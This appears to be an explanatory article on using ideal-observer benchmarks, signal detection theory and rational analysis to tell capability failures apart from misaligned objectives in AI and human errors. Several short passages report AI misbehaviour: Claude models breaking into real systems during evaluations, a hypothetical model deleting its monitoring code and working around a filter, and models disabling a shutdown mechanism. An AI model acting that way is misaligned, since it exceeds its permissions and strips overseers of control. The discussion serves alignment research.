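# Using ideal-observer benchmarks to separate capability limits from misaligned objectives in model errors

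## What is the difference between failing at a goal and pursuing another one?

A system that makes an error may have lacked the skill to do better, or it may have skillfully pursued a different goal from the one its designers intended. Ideal-observer benchmarks are one way to tell these cases apart. An ideal observer is a theoretical solver that does a task as well as the available information and some stated limits allow. Researchers in perception, cognitive science and AI evaluation work out how such a solver would behave and compare a real system's errors with that behavior.

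In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find cheese in a maze using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. Someone who saw only where the agent ended up could conclude either that it cannot find cheese in an unfamiliar maze or that it was heading for the corner and got there without trouble.

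### Terms

An *objective*, or goal, is what a system's behavior is directed at. Researchers write it as a reward function, which assigns points to outcomes, or a loss function, which assigns penalties. The *intended objective* is the one the designers or users want the system to pursue, which here is reaching the cheese. The *behavioral objective* is the one the system appears to optimize, which here is reaching the corner. A *policy* is the rule that determines the system's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation.

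*Capability* is what a system can achieve when it fully applies its information, skills and computation to a task. This is hard to measure because nobody can be sure that a system is doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers a provisional test, under which a model is capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well takes little effort compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a short round of further training.

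An *error* is an output or action that falls short of the intended objective. An *optimal benchmark* is the best possible solver for a stated objective, such as an ideal observer, an optimal policy or a reasoner that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The benchmark is useful because even a perfect solver makes some errors when its information is poor.

An error alone doesn't show that a model has the wrong objective. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a paper about agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf, counts an inefficient or unsuccessful action as aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal. A record without errors doesn't prove that the objective is right either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that a misaligned system may happen to do no harm, and an aligned one may do harm by accident.

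### False beliefs

An agent can also end up in the wrong corner because it is wrong about where the cheese is, even if its objective is the cheese and it navigates well. Langosco and colleagues allow for this in describing a companion experiment, a platform game in which the agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin is elsewhere, they write, the agent "might not recognize the coin" and may competently go to the wrong place. They class this as pursuing a wrong goal, but failing to recognize the coin sounds more like a fault of perception.

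People can explain someone else's behavior by ignorance, false belief or preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes an experiment in which subjects explained an agent's choices among a few shops without knowing whether the agent had accurate information. Some explanations were about ignorance (the agent does not know that one donut store is open), some about false belief (it thinks the noodle shop is open) and some about preference (it likes the other donut store better).

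*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which an observer who knows any two can infer the third. The inference is often easier with animals than with language models. An observer can guess fairly safely what a dog wants, and so can infer from its actions what it believes about some unattended food. With a language model, the observer has only the actions and must guess at the beliefs and desires together.

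The source of a false belief matters when classifying an error. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) gives the hypothetical example of an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because it does not know the line needs maintenance. If nothing in the agent's data pointed to the fault, an ideal observer with the same data would have burned the line out too, so the error reflects missing information. If the data contained a warning and the agent misread it, the error is a failure of skill.

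A system's beliefs can also be biased toward whatever lets it continue. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed break-ins by the company's Claude models to a false belief that the real systems they reached were part of an exercise. After a longer investigation, Anthropic abandoned that diagnosis and found biased reasoning and recklessness.

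### Robustness in two dimensions

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working in situations unlike its training. Engineers usually treat it as a single quantity and measure how far performance drops between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposes two axes instead, one for capability and one for alignment with the training objective, each of which may or may not carry over to a new situation.

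In the maze, an agent whose capability and objective both carry over reaches the cheese wherever it is. If only the capability carries over, the agent walks smoothly to the empty corner, which is *goal misgeneralization*. If the capability does not carry over, the agent wanders or gets stuck, which is a *capability generalization failure*. Its behavior then reveals little about its objective, because an agent that cannot navigate ends up in much the same places whatever its goal.

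More robustness is always better if we measure it on a single axis, but not if we measure it separately for a system's skill and its objective. Skill that carries over to a new situation does good only if the objective carries over too. Mikulik suggests that for some systems, we might prefer total confusion in new situations to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

The axes are also harder to measure than the single drop in performance, and Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure them. A commenter, William_S, proposed inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new situation, then training a fresh system until it scores as well on that reward and counting the training steps. A high count means that the original system was doing something difficult, whether or not anyone wanted it done. The first step is the weak point because many reward functions can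 fit the same behavior.

The two axes are also not fully independent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that propose their own targets and then estimate which ones they can reach. Judging reachability is a skill, and an agent that judges it badly is also more likely to favor a bad target, so one kind of false belief can contribute both to failing at a goal and to pursuing another one.

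### Why the difference matters

Shah, Varma and colleagues produced both failures in the same agent. It had to visit colored spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, a partner bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Standing still or moving at random usually earns a total reward of 0 or 1. When they instead swapped the partner for one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skillfully past every obstacle and earned a large negative reward, far below what random movement earns. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to change course.

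Langosco and colleagues argue that a capability failure risks only accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". Accidents can also be very bad, but a competent system with the wrong goal may, unlike an incompetent one, work around obstacles to reach a bad outcome, even when the obstacle is a person trying to switch it off.

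Mistakes and misalignment also call for different remedies. For mistakes, Shah, Irpan and colleagues recommend more capable systems, staged deployment, automatic checks on the safety of actions, and keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight during training, backed by monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider. Making a system more capable is a poor remedy for a wrong objective. They define misalignment as harm that the system knows the developer did not intend, and they use "know" broadly enough to include a model that training has taught to sincerely believe some harmful action is good. A false belief about what is worth doing therefore counts as misalignment, while a false belief about a transmission line counts as a mistake.

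*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating bad behavior by AI models, gives the example of a model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps while trying to speed the program up, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a user's approval should be enough. If the deletion was deliberate, the model will find a way around the filter. The post lists ten worrying behaviors that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models solving math problems disabled a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation. The behavior disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

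Ordinary records often don't show whether a model failed at its goal or pursued a different one. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and defines misalignment broadly enough to include misdiagnosed bugs and misread requests. In 26.85% of the episodes of misalignment it found, the root cause could not be reliably determined from the log.

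Researchers also disagree about which kind of failure will dominate. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* expected that, as models grow, capability failures would fade and alignment failures would get worse. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Does the split exist?

All of this assumes that a system divides into an objective and a *planner*, the process that turns the objective into a policy. Another commenter on Mikulik's note doubted this assumption and asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. If an image classifier's objective was to classify pandas accurately and it mislabels one, why not say that the objective failed to carry over?

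One answer uses the example of a robot that plans by searching through possible movements. Engineers write its reward function by hand, and in a new environment it often scores badly because the search is too weak to find a good plan. The objective in the code is unchanged, and only the planner has failed. A skeptic can still assume that the robot's clumsy movements were optimal and work out a reward function that they maximize, which will differ from the one the engineers wrote. The reply is that this shows only that we can't separate a system's goal from its ability by looking at behavior without further assumptions, and in practice people have further information. They can retrain a model slightly or change its prompt and see whether the failure goes away.

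Trained neural networks are a harder case than the robot, since nobody wrote an objective into them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) re-examined one of the maze agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. It went to the cheese in about 71% of them. Using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, they could predict its choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. They concluded that the network has several goals and pursues different ones in different surroundings. Langosco and colleagues had found a similar inconsistency in the coin game, where the part of the agent that chooses actions kept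 moving it right, while the part that estimates future reward gave its highest values to standing beside the end wall.

A wrong goal can also look exactly like a lack of skill. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) mentions a system that learned to treat skin tumors photographed next to a ruler as malignant. The system may be very good at that, but it is bad at diagnosing cancer from more varied photographs.

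How much this matters depends on what counts as a goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two philosophers' views. For Jerry Fodor, beliefs and desires are real internal representations that cause actions. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming it has one. On Fodor's view, going to the wrong corner proves little about a system's goal until someone looks inside the network. Shah, Varma and colleagues follow Dennett, and their definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a desire to pursue it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a formal measure close to Dennett's view, which scores goal-directedness by how well an assumed utility function predicts a system's behavior. It also warns that such inferences weaken when conditions change.

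The distinction is useful in practice because the two labels predict different behavior. An agent that cannot navigate should wander in a new maze, while one that is heading for the corner should get there efficiently even when the cheese is at the opposite end. The findings of Mini and colleagues complicate the second label, since their agent goes for the cheese when it is close and otherwise often for the corner. That description is still about goals, though, and it predicts better than the simple guess in mazes held back from the fitting. Engineers built the planning robot with a separate planner and goal, but for a trained network the split is a model of its behavior, worth keeping as long as it predicts well.

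### The basic method

The method is to fix an objective, compute the best possible behavior for it under stated information and limits, and examine the errors that the best possible behavior would not have made. The usual measure of the shortfall is *regret*:

regret = expected reward of an optimal policy − expected reward of the system's policy

In an invented example, an agent earns one point for each of 100 mazes in which it touches the cheese, and the optimal policy scores 100. Agent A reaches the upper right corner in all 100 mazes and touches the cheese in 12 because it happens to be on the way. Agent B also touches the cheese in 12 but reaches the corner in only 9. Both have a regret of 88, so regret on the intended objective doesn't distinguish them. If the point is given for reaching the corner instead, agent A's regret drops to 0, which shows that it behaves optimally for a different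 objective. Agent B's regret rises to 91, so it does badly on both objectives.

The information given to the benchmark matters as much as the objective. Suppose the optimal solver cannot see the cheese and knows only that it has always been in the upper right corner. Its best strategy for reaching the cheese is to go there. Measured against that solver, agent A has no regret on the intended objective either, and its errors come from being unable to see the cheese.

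Shah, Varma and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in a small grid world, where an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The optimal policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. One agent trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and another trained on episodes of 200 steps. They then ran both agents for 200 steps, long enough for the agents to destroy all the monsters in many episodes. The agent trained on long episodes switched to apples, while the agent trained on short ones kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples.

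If the agent had become less skilled in general, it would have collected fewer shields as well as fewer apples. Instead, most of its errors come after the monsters are gone, and they all favor shields, as if it valued shields for their own sake. But a false belief would produce similar errors, because an agent that expected more monsters could reasonably stock up on shields to protect its score.

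## How does an ideal observer separate weak perception from a different preference?

Perception researchers have long dealt with a simpler version of the problem that the shield-collecting agent poses. A person looks at a noisy image and reports whether it contains a target. A wrong report may come from poor eyesight, a mistaken idea of how often targets appear, or a preference for one kind of error over another. Researchers use *signal detection theory* to measure eyesight separately from the other two causes.

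### Signal detection theory

Geisler (1989), in *Sequential Ideal-Observer Analysis of Visual Discriminations*, traces the use of ideal observers in vision research to work by Hessel de Vries and Albert Rose in the 1940s. The number of photons reaching the eye varies randomly from moment to moment, so even a perfect detector will sometimes mistake a fluctuation in the background for a faint spot of light. De Vries and Rose calculated that the brightness a spot needs for such a detector to find it grows with the square root of the background's brightness. Human thresholds follow this rule only over a limited range, which may be why vision scientists paid the theory little attention. Geisler thinks they misunderstood its purpose. An ideal observer shows the best performance the light allows, so a person who does worse is losing information somewhere between the surface of the eye and the answer.

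In the 1950s, researchers studying hearing and vision developed a general theory of detection, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook. In this theory, every look at the image produces an internal reading, a single number that tends to be higher when the target is there. Noise can produce a high reading without a target or a low reading with one. The observer answers "yes" whenever the reading passes a cutoff. A "yes" is a *hit* if the target is there and a *false alarm* if it is not. A "no" is a *miss* if the target is there.

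*Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average reading with a target and the average reading without one, in standard deviations of the noise. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. An observer with a negative c says "yes" readily, and one with a positive c takes more convincing. If the readings follow bell curves of equal width, a researcher can calculate both quantities from the rates of hits and false alarms:

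d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion to standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. *Characterizing the Effects of Stimulus and Neural Variability on Perceptual Performance* (Geisler, Burge and colleagues, 2014) describes a check on these assumptions. The experimenter shifts the observer's criterion, for instance by changing the payoffs, and sees whether hits and false alarms change together as the measured d′ predicts.

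A low d′ may be the fault of the observer or of the images. *Efficiency*, which Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall defined in 1958, corrects for the images by comparing the observer with an ideal one that has the same images to work from:

efficiency = (observer's d′ / ideal observer's d′)²

*Ideal Observers and Efficiency* (Gold, Abbey and colleagues, 2009) explains that an efficiency of 100% would mean the observer loses no task-relevant information. The measure also allows a fair comparison between an easy task and a hard one, because the ideal observer does worse on the hard one too.

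### Prior, likelihood and loss

To work out what an ideal observer would answer, a researcher has to specify the task completely, including the possible states of the world (here, target or no target) and the answers the observer can give. *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes the other parts. The *prior* is the probability of each state before the observer looks. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data in each state. The *loss function* here sets a penalty for each answer in each state.

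The ideal observer combines the prior and the likelihood by Bayes' rule to get the *posterior*, which is the probability of each state given the data:

p(state | data) = p(data | state) × p(state) / p(data)

It then works out the average loss for each answer, using the posterior probabilities as weights, and gives the answer with the lowest average. In a yes-or-no task where correct answers cost nothing, this means saying "yes" when

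p(data | target) / p(data | no target) > [p(no target) × cost of a false alarm] / [p(target) × cost of a miss]

The left side contains all the evidence from the image, and weak perception makes that evidence less informative. The right side is a threshold that the observer could set before the image appears, based on how common it expects targets to be and how bad it considers each kind of error. For bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of the right side divided by d′. If targets appear half the time and the two errors are equally bad, the right side is 1 and the best criterion is 0.

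### Two observers with the same accuracy

Suppose that two people examine a large set of scans, half of which show a tumor.

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.62 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | 0 | −1 |
| Tumors missed | 38% | 7% |
| False alarms on healthy scans | 38% | 69% |
| Scans judged correctly | 62% | 62% |

The two observers are equally accurate but err for different reasons. Observer A sees poorly and treats the two kinds of error alike. With a d′ of 0.62, it could not raise its accuracy by moving its criterion. Observer B sees better but says "tumor" on slight evidence. If it moved its criterion to 0, it would judge 69% of the scans correctly, so its criterion accounts for a regret of 7 percentage points in accuracy relative to an ideal observer of the same sensitivity. If the scans allow a d′ of 1 at best, B's efficiency is 100% and A's is 0.62², or 38%.

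Observer B's criterion is optimal for a different objective, which penalizes a miss about 2.7 times as heavily as a false alarm. Many patients would want whoever reads their scans to have these priorities. With penalties of 2.7 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, B loses an average of 0.44 points per scan. B would lose 0.57 with its criterion at 0, and A loses 0.70.

### Belief or preference?

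The same criterion is optimal if both errors are equally bad and scans with tumors are 2.7 times as common as healthy ones. Observer B might have come from a clinic where that was true, and where this criterion made it right more than three-quarters of the time. In the new set, it would then be acting on a false belief about how common tumors are, without minding misses more than false alarms. Because the optimal criterion depends only on the product of the two ratios, an observer that thinks scans with tumors are 1.65 times as common as healthy ones and minds misses 1.65 times as much as false alarms will also use it.

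d′ and c separate weak perception from a shifted criterion, but they don't show whether the shift comes from a belief or a preference. This ambiguity is general because, under the complete class theorem cited in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, any admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one prior and loss function.

Experimenters can try to resolve this ambiguity by controlling the prior and the payoffs separately. In the studies that Rahnev and Denison review, people usually move their criterion in the right direction when one answer becomes more likely or better paid, but not far enough. Even when a change in frequency and a change in payoff call for the same shift, most studies find that people fall further short with payoffs. One explanation is that people want to be right as well as to earn money. The same criterion serves both aims when one target is simply more common,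 but the aims conflict when a payoff favors one answer, so people compromise. On this account, part of the shortfall is a preference that the experimenter left out of the loss function. However, Green and Swets found the opposite pattern.

Searches for rare targets are another case where people could do better than they do. Trained doctors and airport screeners miss too many tumors and weapons. In two studies by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, searchers who first did a round with frequent targets and feedback then searched for longer and missed fewer targets. This counts against a fixed limit on their perception as the explanation, but it doesn't show whether the first round changed what they expected to find or how much they valued speed.

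Fan, Gold and Ding (2018), in *Ongoing, rational calibration of reward-driven perceptual biases*, studied three monkeys that judged moving patterns for unequal rewards. The monkeys shifted their choices toward the answer with the larger reward, but the size of the shift differed slightly and systematically from the one that would have earned the most. Fan and colleagues argue that the monkeys were settling for solutions that were good enough, rather than showing the poor learning or physical limits that researchers often use to explain such gaps.

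Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, built different combinations of prior and loss function that call for the same optimal behavior, then switched people from one combination to another. Someone who has learned good responses by trial and error has no reason to react to the switch, but someone who keeps separate estimates of the prior and the losses has to revise both, and may respond differently in the meantime. People's behavior was consistent with separate estimates when they reproduced time intervals, but not when they corrected for a rotation between their movements and what they saw. The second result is a reason for caution about observer B, which may have neither the belief nor the preference that would make its criterion optimal, and may only have learned which answers are rewarded.

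### Finding where information is lost

Low efficiency shows that an observer loses information, but not where. *Sequential ideal-observer analysis*, which Geisler introduced, locates the loss by adding known limits one at a time. The researcher first calculates how well an ideal observer would do with all the light that reaches the eye. The next ideal observer gets only the light that passes through the lens and fluids of the eye, and later ones are also limited by the blur of the optics and the size and spacing of the receptor cells. Each makes optimal use of the information it receives. The drop in performance from one ideal observer to the next measures the information lost at that stage, and the gap between the last one and a real person measures what the person's nervous system loses.

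Geisler compared an ideal observer with measurements by Martin Banks and colleagues, in which two people detected patches of fine stripes. People are worse at seeing finer stripes, but the ideal observer with all the optical limits built in gets worse at almost exactly the same rate, so the decline comes from the light and the eye rather than the brain. Human sensitivity was still 20 to 30 times lower than ideal at all stripe widths. A later experiment cut that gap to about 4 times by using patches with fewer stripes and adding some contrast to the background pattern. The gap probably shrank because the ideal observer uses every stripe in a patch, while human vision pools only a few.

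In other tasks, people do almost as well as the ideal observer, which leaves little to explain. Geisler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw two short edges on either side of an obstruction and judged whether they belonged to the same contour. People were right 83% of the time and the ideal observer was right 87% of the time, so most of the difficulty comes from the images.

Adding a limit to an ideal observer can also account for individual errors. In another task that Geisler and colleagues report, people estimated the brightness of a missing pixel in a photograph. Their mean squared error was about 246, compared with about 90 for a near-ideal observer. The retina passes on contrast with the surroundings more than raw brightness. When the researchers gave the near-ideal observer contrast instead of brightness, it did about as well as people, and it predicted fairly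 well which patches they would get wrong and by how much. Predicting individual errors is much stronger evidence for this limit than matching the average, since many different limits could have raised the average error to 246.

*The Bayesian boom* describes this gradual refinement as a way to discover mechanisms, and compares it to the principle of charity, under which we look for a sensible interpretation of what people do before calling it an error. Charity goes too far if researchers can add any limit they like, because they can then make any behavior look like the best the observer could do, and will mistake a preference for an inability. Geisler's analysis avoids this because its limits come from separate measurements of the eye, and nothing is adjusted to make the observer's errors fit.

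Information can also be lost after perception. In *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, Yeon and Rahnev (2020) ran four experiments in which people chose among several options. They compared models of what information was available when people made their decisions, and concluded that most of the sensory information had been lost by then. Someone who measured only the final choices could easily mistake this loss for weak perception.

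### Is human perception near-optimal?

Many perception researchers have concluded that people come close to the ideal. Much of their evidence comes from *cue combination*, in which a person estimates one quantity from two sources. If the errors of the two sources are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate is an average that weights each source by its reliability, the inverse of its variance:

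weight on source 1 = (1 / variance 1) / (1 / variance 1 + 1 / variance 2)

If sight gives the height of a block with a standard deviation of 1 mm and touch with one of 2 mm, sight should get 80% of the weight and touch 20%. Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this kind of weighting in 2002. They measured how well people judged the height of a rectangle by sight alone and by touch alone, then used those measurements to predict the weights and precision when people used both senses. The predictions fitted well, and many later studies found the same with other senses.

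Rahnev and Denison collected evidence that people's perceptual judgments are not always optimal. In some studies, people trust one sense more than its reliability warrants, and in others they do no better with two sources of information than with one. Children generally don't combine sources optimally until they are about 10. Group averages can also hide individuals who are far from optimal. Rahnev and Denison reanalyzed an experiment in which 17 people each completed four sessions of judging whether a pattern was tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. In 57 of the 68 sessions, the person favored one answer significantly more than an unbiased observer would, and people's biases tended to persist from one day to the next.

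Rahnev and Denison sort the possible explanations for the same bias by which component of the ideal observer is wrong. People may always give the same answer when they are unsure, which is a poor decision rule. One tilt may produce noisier readings than the other, which would make even an optimal observer look biased. In detection tasks, some people may avoid false alarms because claiming to see something that isn't there feels like lying, which changes their loss function. These explanations are hard to tell apart. *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* notes that faulty calculation is difficult to separate from a failure to learn or recall the right prior. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* notes that many reports of suboptimal behavior cannot separate a fundamentally wrong strategy from a sound one carried out imprecisely, and proposes fitting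 models that vary strategy and precision independently.

Rahnev and Denison recommend that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of how people decide. The journal published 27 commentaries on their article. Some defended optimality as a working assumption, arguing that natural selection favors organisms that act as well as they can. Others agreed that the question was badly posed, but argued that perceptual distortions help the brain code information efficiently. If so, the distortions might be optimal once the benchmark includes the resources that coding uses. The opposite complaint was that even the word "suboptimal" keeps the optimum as the standard.

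More recently, continuing this argument, Goris tested in *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information* whether people's confidence in what they see takes account of what was likely beforehand, as an ideal observer's would. It seemed not to. In *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf (2026) tried to infer the losses that people act on instead of assuming them, and found that these losses include effort.

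An ideal observer remains a valid benchmark however this dispute ends, because it defines the best performance the information allows. The dispute does weaken the inference from a criterion to a preference. The conclusion that observer B considers a miss 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm assumes that B sets its criterion optimally, but people usually move theirs too little. If B moved its criterion only half as far as it should, its real ratio would be about 7.4, and the analysis would badly understate how much B cares about missing a tumor.

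### Language models as observers

In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) gave tests of this kind to nine language models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two line lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. For all but the last task, the researchers supplied the information as text, as an image or as both. They asked for only a number, without reasoning, although GPT-5 Mini's reasoning could be reduced but not turned off. They scaled the errors so that always answering with the middle of the range scores 1 and perfect answers score 0.

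The strongest models did about as well as a group of human volunteers, or better. Some also showed a pattern seen in humans. Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line ratios, for example, leaned toward the middle of the range. An observer with noisy perception should do this, because under its prior extreme values are less likely than they look. The models could form a prior because each prompt included earlier trials and the model's own answers to them. When the researchers added a deliberately wrong range for earlier values, errors generally grew, and because the task was the same, the added error came from a bad prior.

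Ma and colleagues also checked whether models adapt as a Bayesian observer would. They blurred the images, lengthened the history of earlier trials, or told the model that the data were noisy, all of which should make an observer rely more on its prior. Each shift in the right direction earned a point and each shift in the wrong direction lost one, for a total between −15 and 15. GPT-5 Mini's scores total 11.9, Llama-4 Maverick's 10.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's 0.7. One of the five changes told the model to behave like a Bayesian observer, so part of a high score may reflect instruction-following. The score also doesn't measure the size of a shift, so a model can get the maximum score while adjusting far too little.

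The researchers then took the best weighted average of each model's text-only and image-only answers and compared it with the model's answers when given both text and image. Llama-4 Maverick beat this benchmark. No observer can beat a true ideal, but this benchmark is optimal only among methods that take a weighted average. Ma and colleagues found that a more flexible, nonlinear formula described Llama's combined answers better, which suggests that the model was extracting something from the pair of inputs that an average cannot.

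GPT-5 Mini fell well short of the benchmark, most clearly on the winding path. Its error there was 0.01 with text alone and 0.2 with the image alone, the lowest image-only error of any model. If those errors were independent noise, the reliability formula would give the image about a quarter of 1% of the weight, so the model should have relied almost entirely on the text. Instead, the image moved its answers away from the nearly perfect ones it could give from text alone.

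The loss arises when the model combines the two sources, much as Yeon and Rahnev found that people lose information between sensing and deciding. The combined prompt contained the same text, and the model read the path description almost perfectly when it had nothing else, so it had the information and could read it. Ma and colleagues call this a dissociation between capability and strategy. But combining sources well is itself a skill, and the model may be unable to judge how much less accurate its estimates from the image are. It may also treat an image in the prompt as something the user wants it to use, in which case it is pursuing a slightly different objective from accuracy. To find out, one could supply both inputs and tell the model to rely on the text alone. If the error fell back to 0.01, the model could disregard the image, and we would need to explain why it hadn't done so without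 the instruction. If the error stayed high, the image would be interfering with a skill that the model has only when it gets the text by itself.

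## How does rational analysis work out what behavior is for?

In an ideal-observer study, the researcher chooses an objective, such as reporting correctly whether a scan shows a tumor, and measures how far people fall short of it. *Rational analysis* instead starts with what people do. The researcher proposes an objective and asks whether the behavior is close to optimal for it in the environment where people normally live. If it is, the objective may explain the behavior. Chater and Oaksford's *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition* gives the example of birds building nests, which is explained by the need to shelter eggs.

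People can have such an objective without knowing it and without doing the researcher's calculations. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, compare the method to aerodynamics, which helps explain how birds fly without describing their bones and muscles.

### Anderson's six steps

The psychologist John Anderson introduced rational analysis in 1990 and divided it into six steps:

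1. State exactly what the system's goals are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about the system's computational limits.
4. Derive the optimal behavior from the goals, environment and limits.
5. Compare that behavior with the experimental evidence.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and start again.

One of Anderson's main applications of rational analysis was to memory. He and Robert Milson assumed that the goal is to find memories when they are useful, whereas forgetting would look like a defect if the goal were to keep everything. They also assumed that the mind looks through memories one at a time. The best policy is then to start with the memories a person is most likely to need and stop when further searching is no longer likely to be worth the effort. Lieder and Griffiths report in *Resource-rational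 analysis* (2020) that this model correctly predicted how the speed and accuracy of recall depend on how often, how recently and at what intervals people have practiced something.

### The Wason card task

The best-known attempt to show that an apparent failure is really a success concerns a puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the following rule is true?

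*If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other side.*

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on the back and the 7 might have a vowel, so the correct answer is A and 7. The K doesn't matter because the rule is only about vowels. The 2 doesn't matter either, because the rule allows even numbers to go with consonants.

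In results that Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason published in 1970, only 4% of people chose exactly A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, pooled 34 versions of the task with 845 people in all. On average, 89% turned over the A, 62% the 2, 25% the 7 and 16% the K.

### Turning cards for information

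Oaksford and Chater propose that people try to learn as much as they can about whether the rule holds, rather than looking only for cards that could refute it. Suppose you want to know whether eating tripe makes people sick. You would ask people who have eaten tripe how they feel, and you might well ask people who feel sick what they have eaten. Asking healthy people what they have eaten could refute the hypothesis, but you would usually learn little because most of them will not have eaten tripe.

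To make this precise, Oaksford and Chater compare two hypotheses. Either every vowel has an even number on the back, or letters and numbers are unrelated. They measure a person's uncertainty in bits:

uncertainty = −Σ P(hypothesis) × log₂ P(hypothesis)

If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and if one of them is certain, it is 0. The value of turning a card is how much it should reduce the uncertainty on average:

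expected information gain = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after turning the card

For example, suppose 10% of cards have a vowel, and 10% of the consonant cards have an even number. If letters and numbers are unrelated, 10% of the vowel cards also have an even number.

- **A:** There is a 55% chance of finding an even number, which would raise the probability of the rule from 50% to 91% and leave 0.44 bits of uncertainty. An odd number would refute the rule and leave none. The average uncertainty afterward is 0.24 bits, so the gain is 0.76.
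- **2:** A vowel is on the back with a probability of 53% if the rule holds and 10% if it doesn't. Finding one would raise the probability of the rule to 84%, and finding a consonant would lower it to 34%. The gain is 0.16.
- **7:** A vowel would refute the rule, but the chance of finding one is only 5%. A consonant would raise the probability of the rule only to 53%. The gain is 0.05.
- **K:** Both hypotheses make the same prediction, so the gain is 0.

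The order is the same as the order in which people prefer the cards. It changes if vowels and even numbers are common:

| Card | People who turn it | Needed by logic | Gain if both are rare (10%) | Gain if both are common (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | Yes | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 62% | No | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 25% | Yes | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| K | 16% | No | 0 | 0 |

When both properties are common, someone who seeks information should turn the same cards as a logician. The popular answer therefore isn't a good one just because people aim to gain information instead of refuting the rule. They must also assume that both properties are rare, an assumption Oaksford and Chater call the *rarity assumption*. In this example, the 7 becomes more informative than the 2 when the two percentages reach about 20%.

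### Are the properties rare?

Vowels make up 5 of the 26 letters, and half of all whole numbers are even. If people went by those frequencies, the 7 would provide about six times as much information as the 2. The popular answer would then be a mistake even for someone seeking information, caused by a false belief about the cards.

Oaksford and Chater defend the assumption by arguing that people bring it from everyday life, where rules usually connect uncommon things. For example, few people have HIV, and few have AIDS. They also cite Anderson, who fitted a model to people's judgments about causes and found that people seemed to expect a cause to be present about 25% of the time and an effect about 27% of the time. They acknowledge that testing the assumption properly would require studying the environment.

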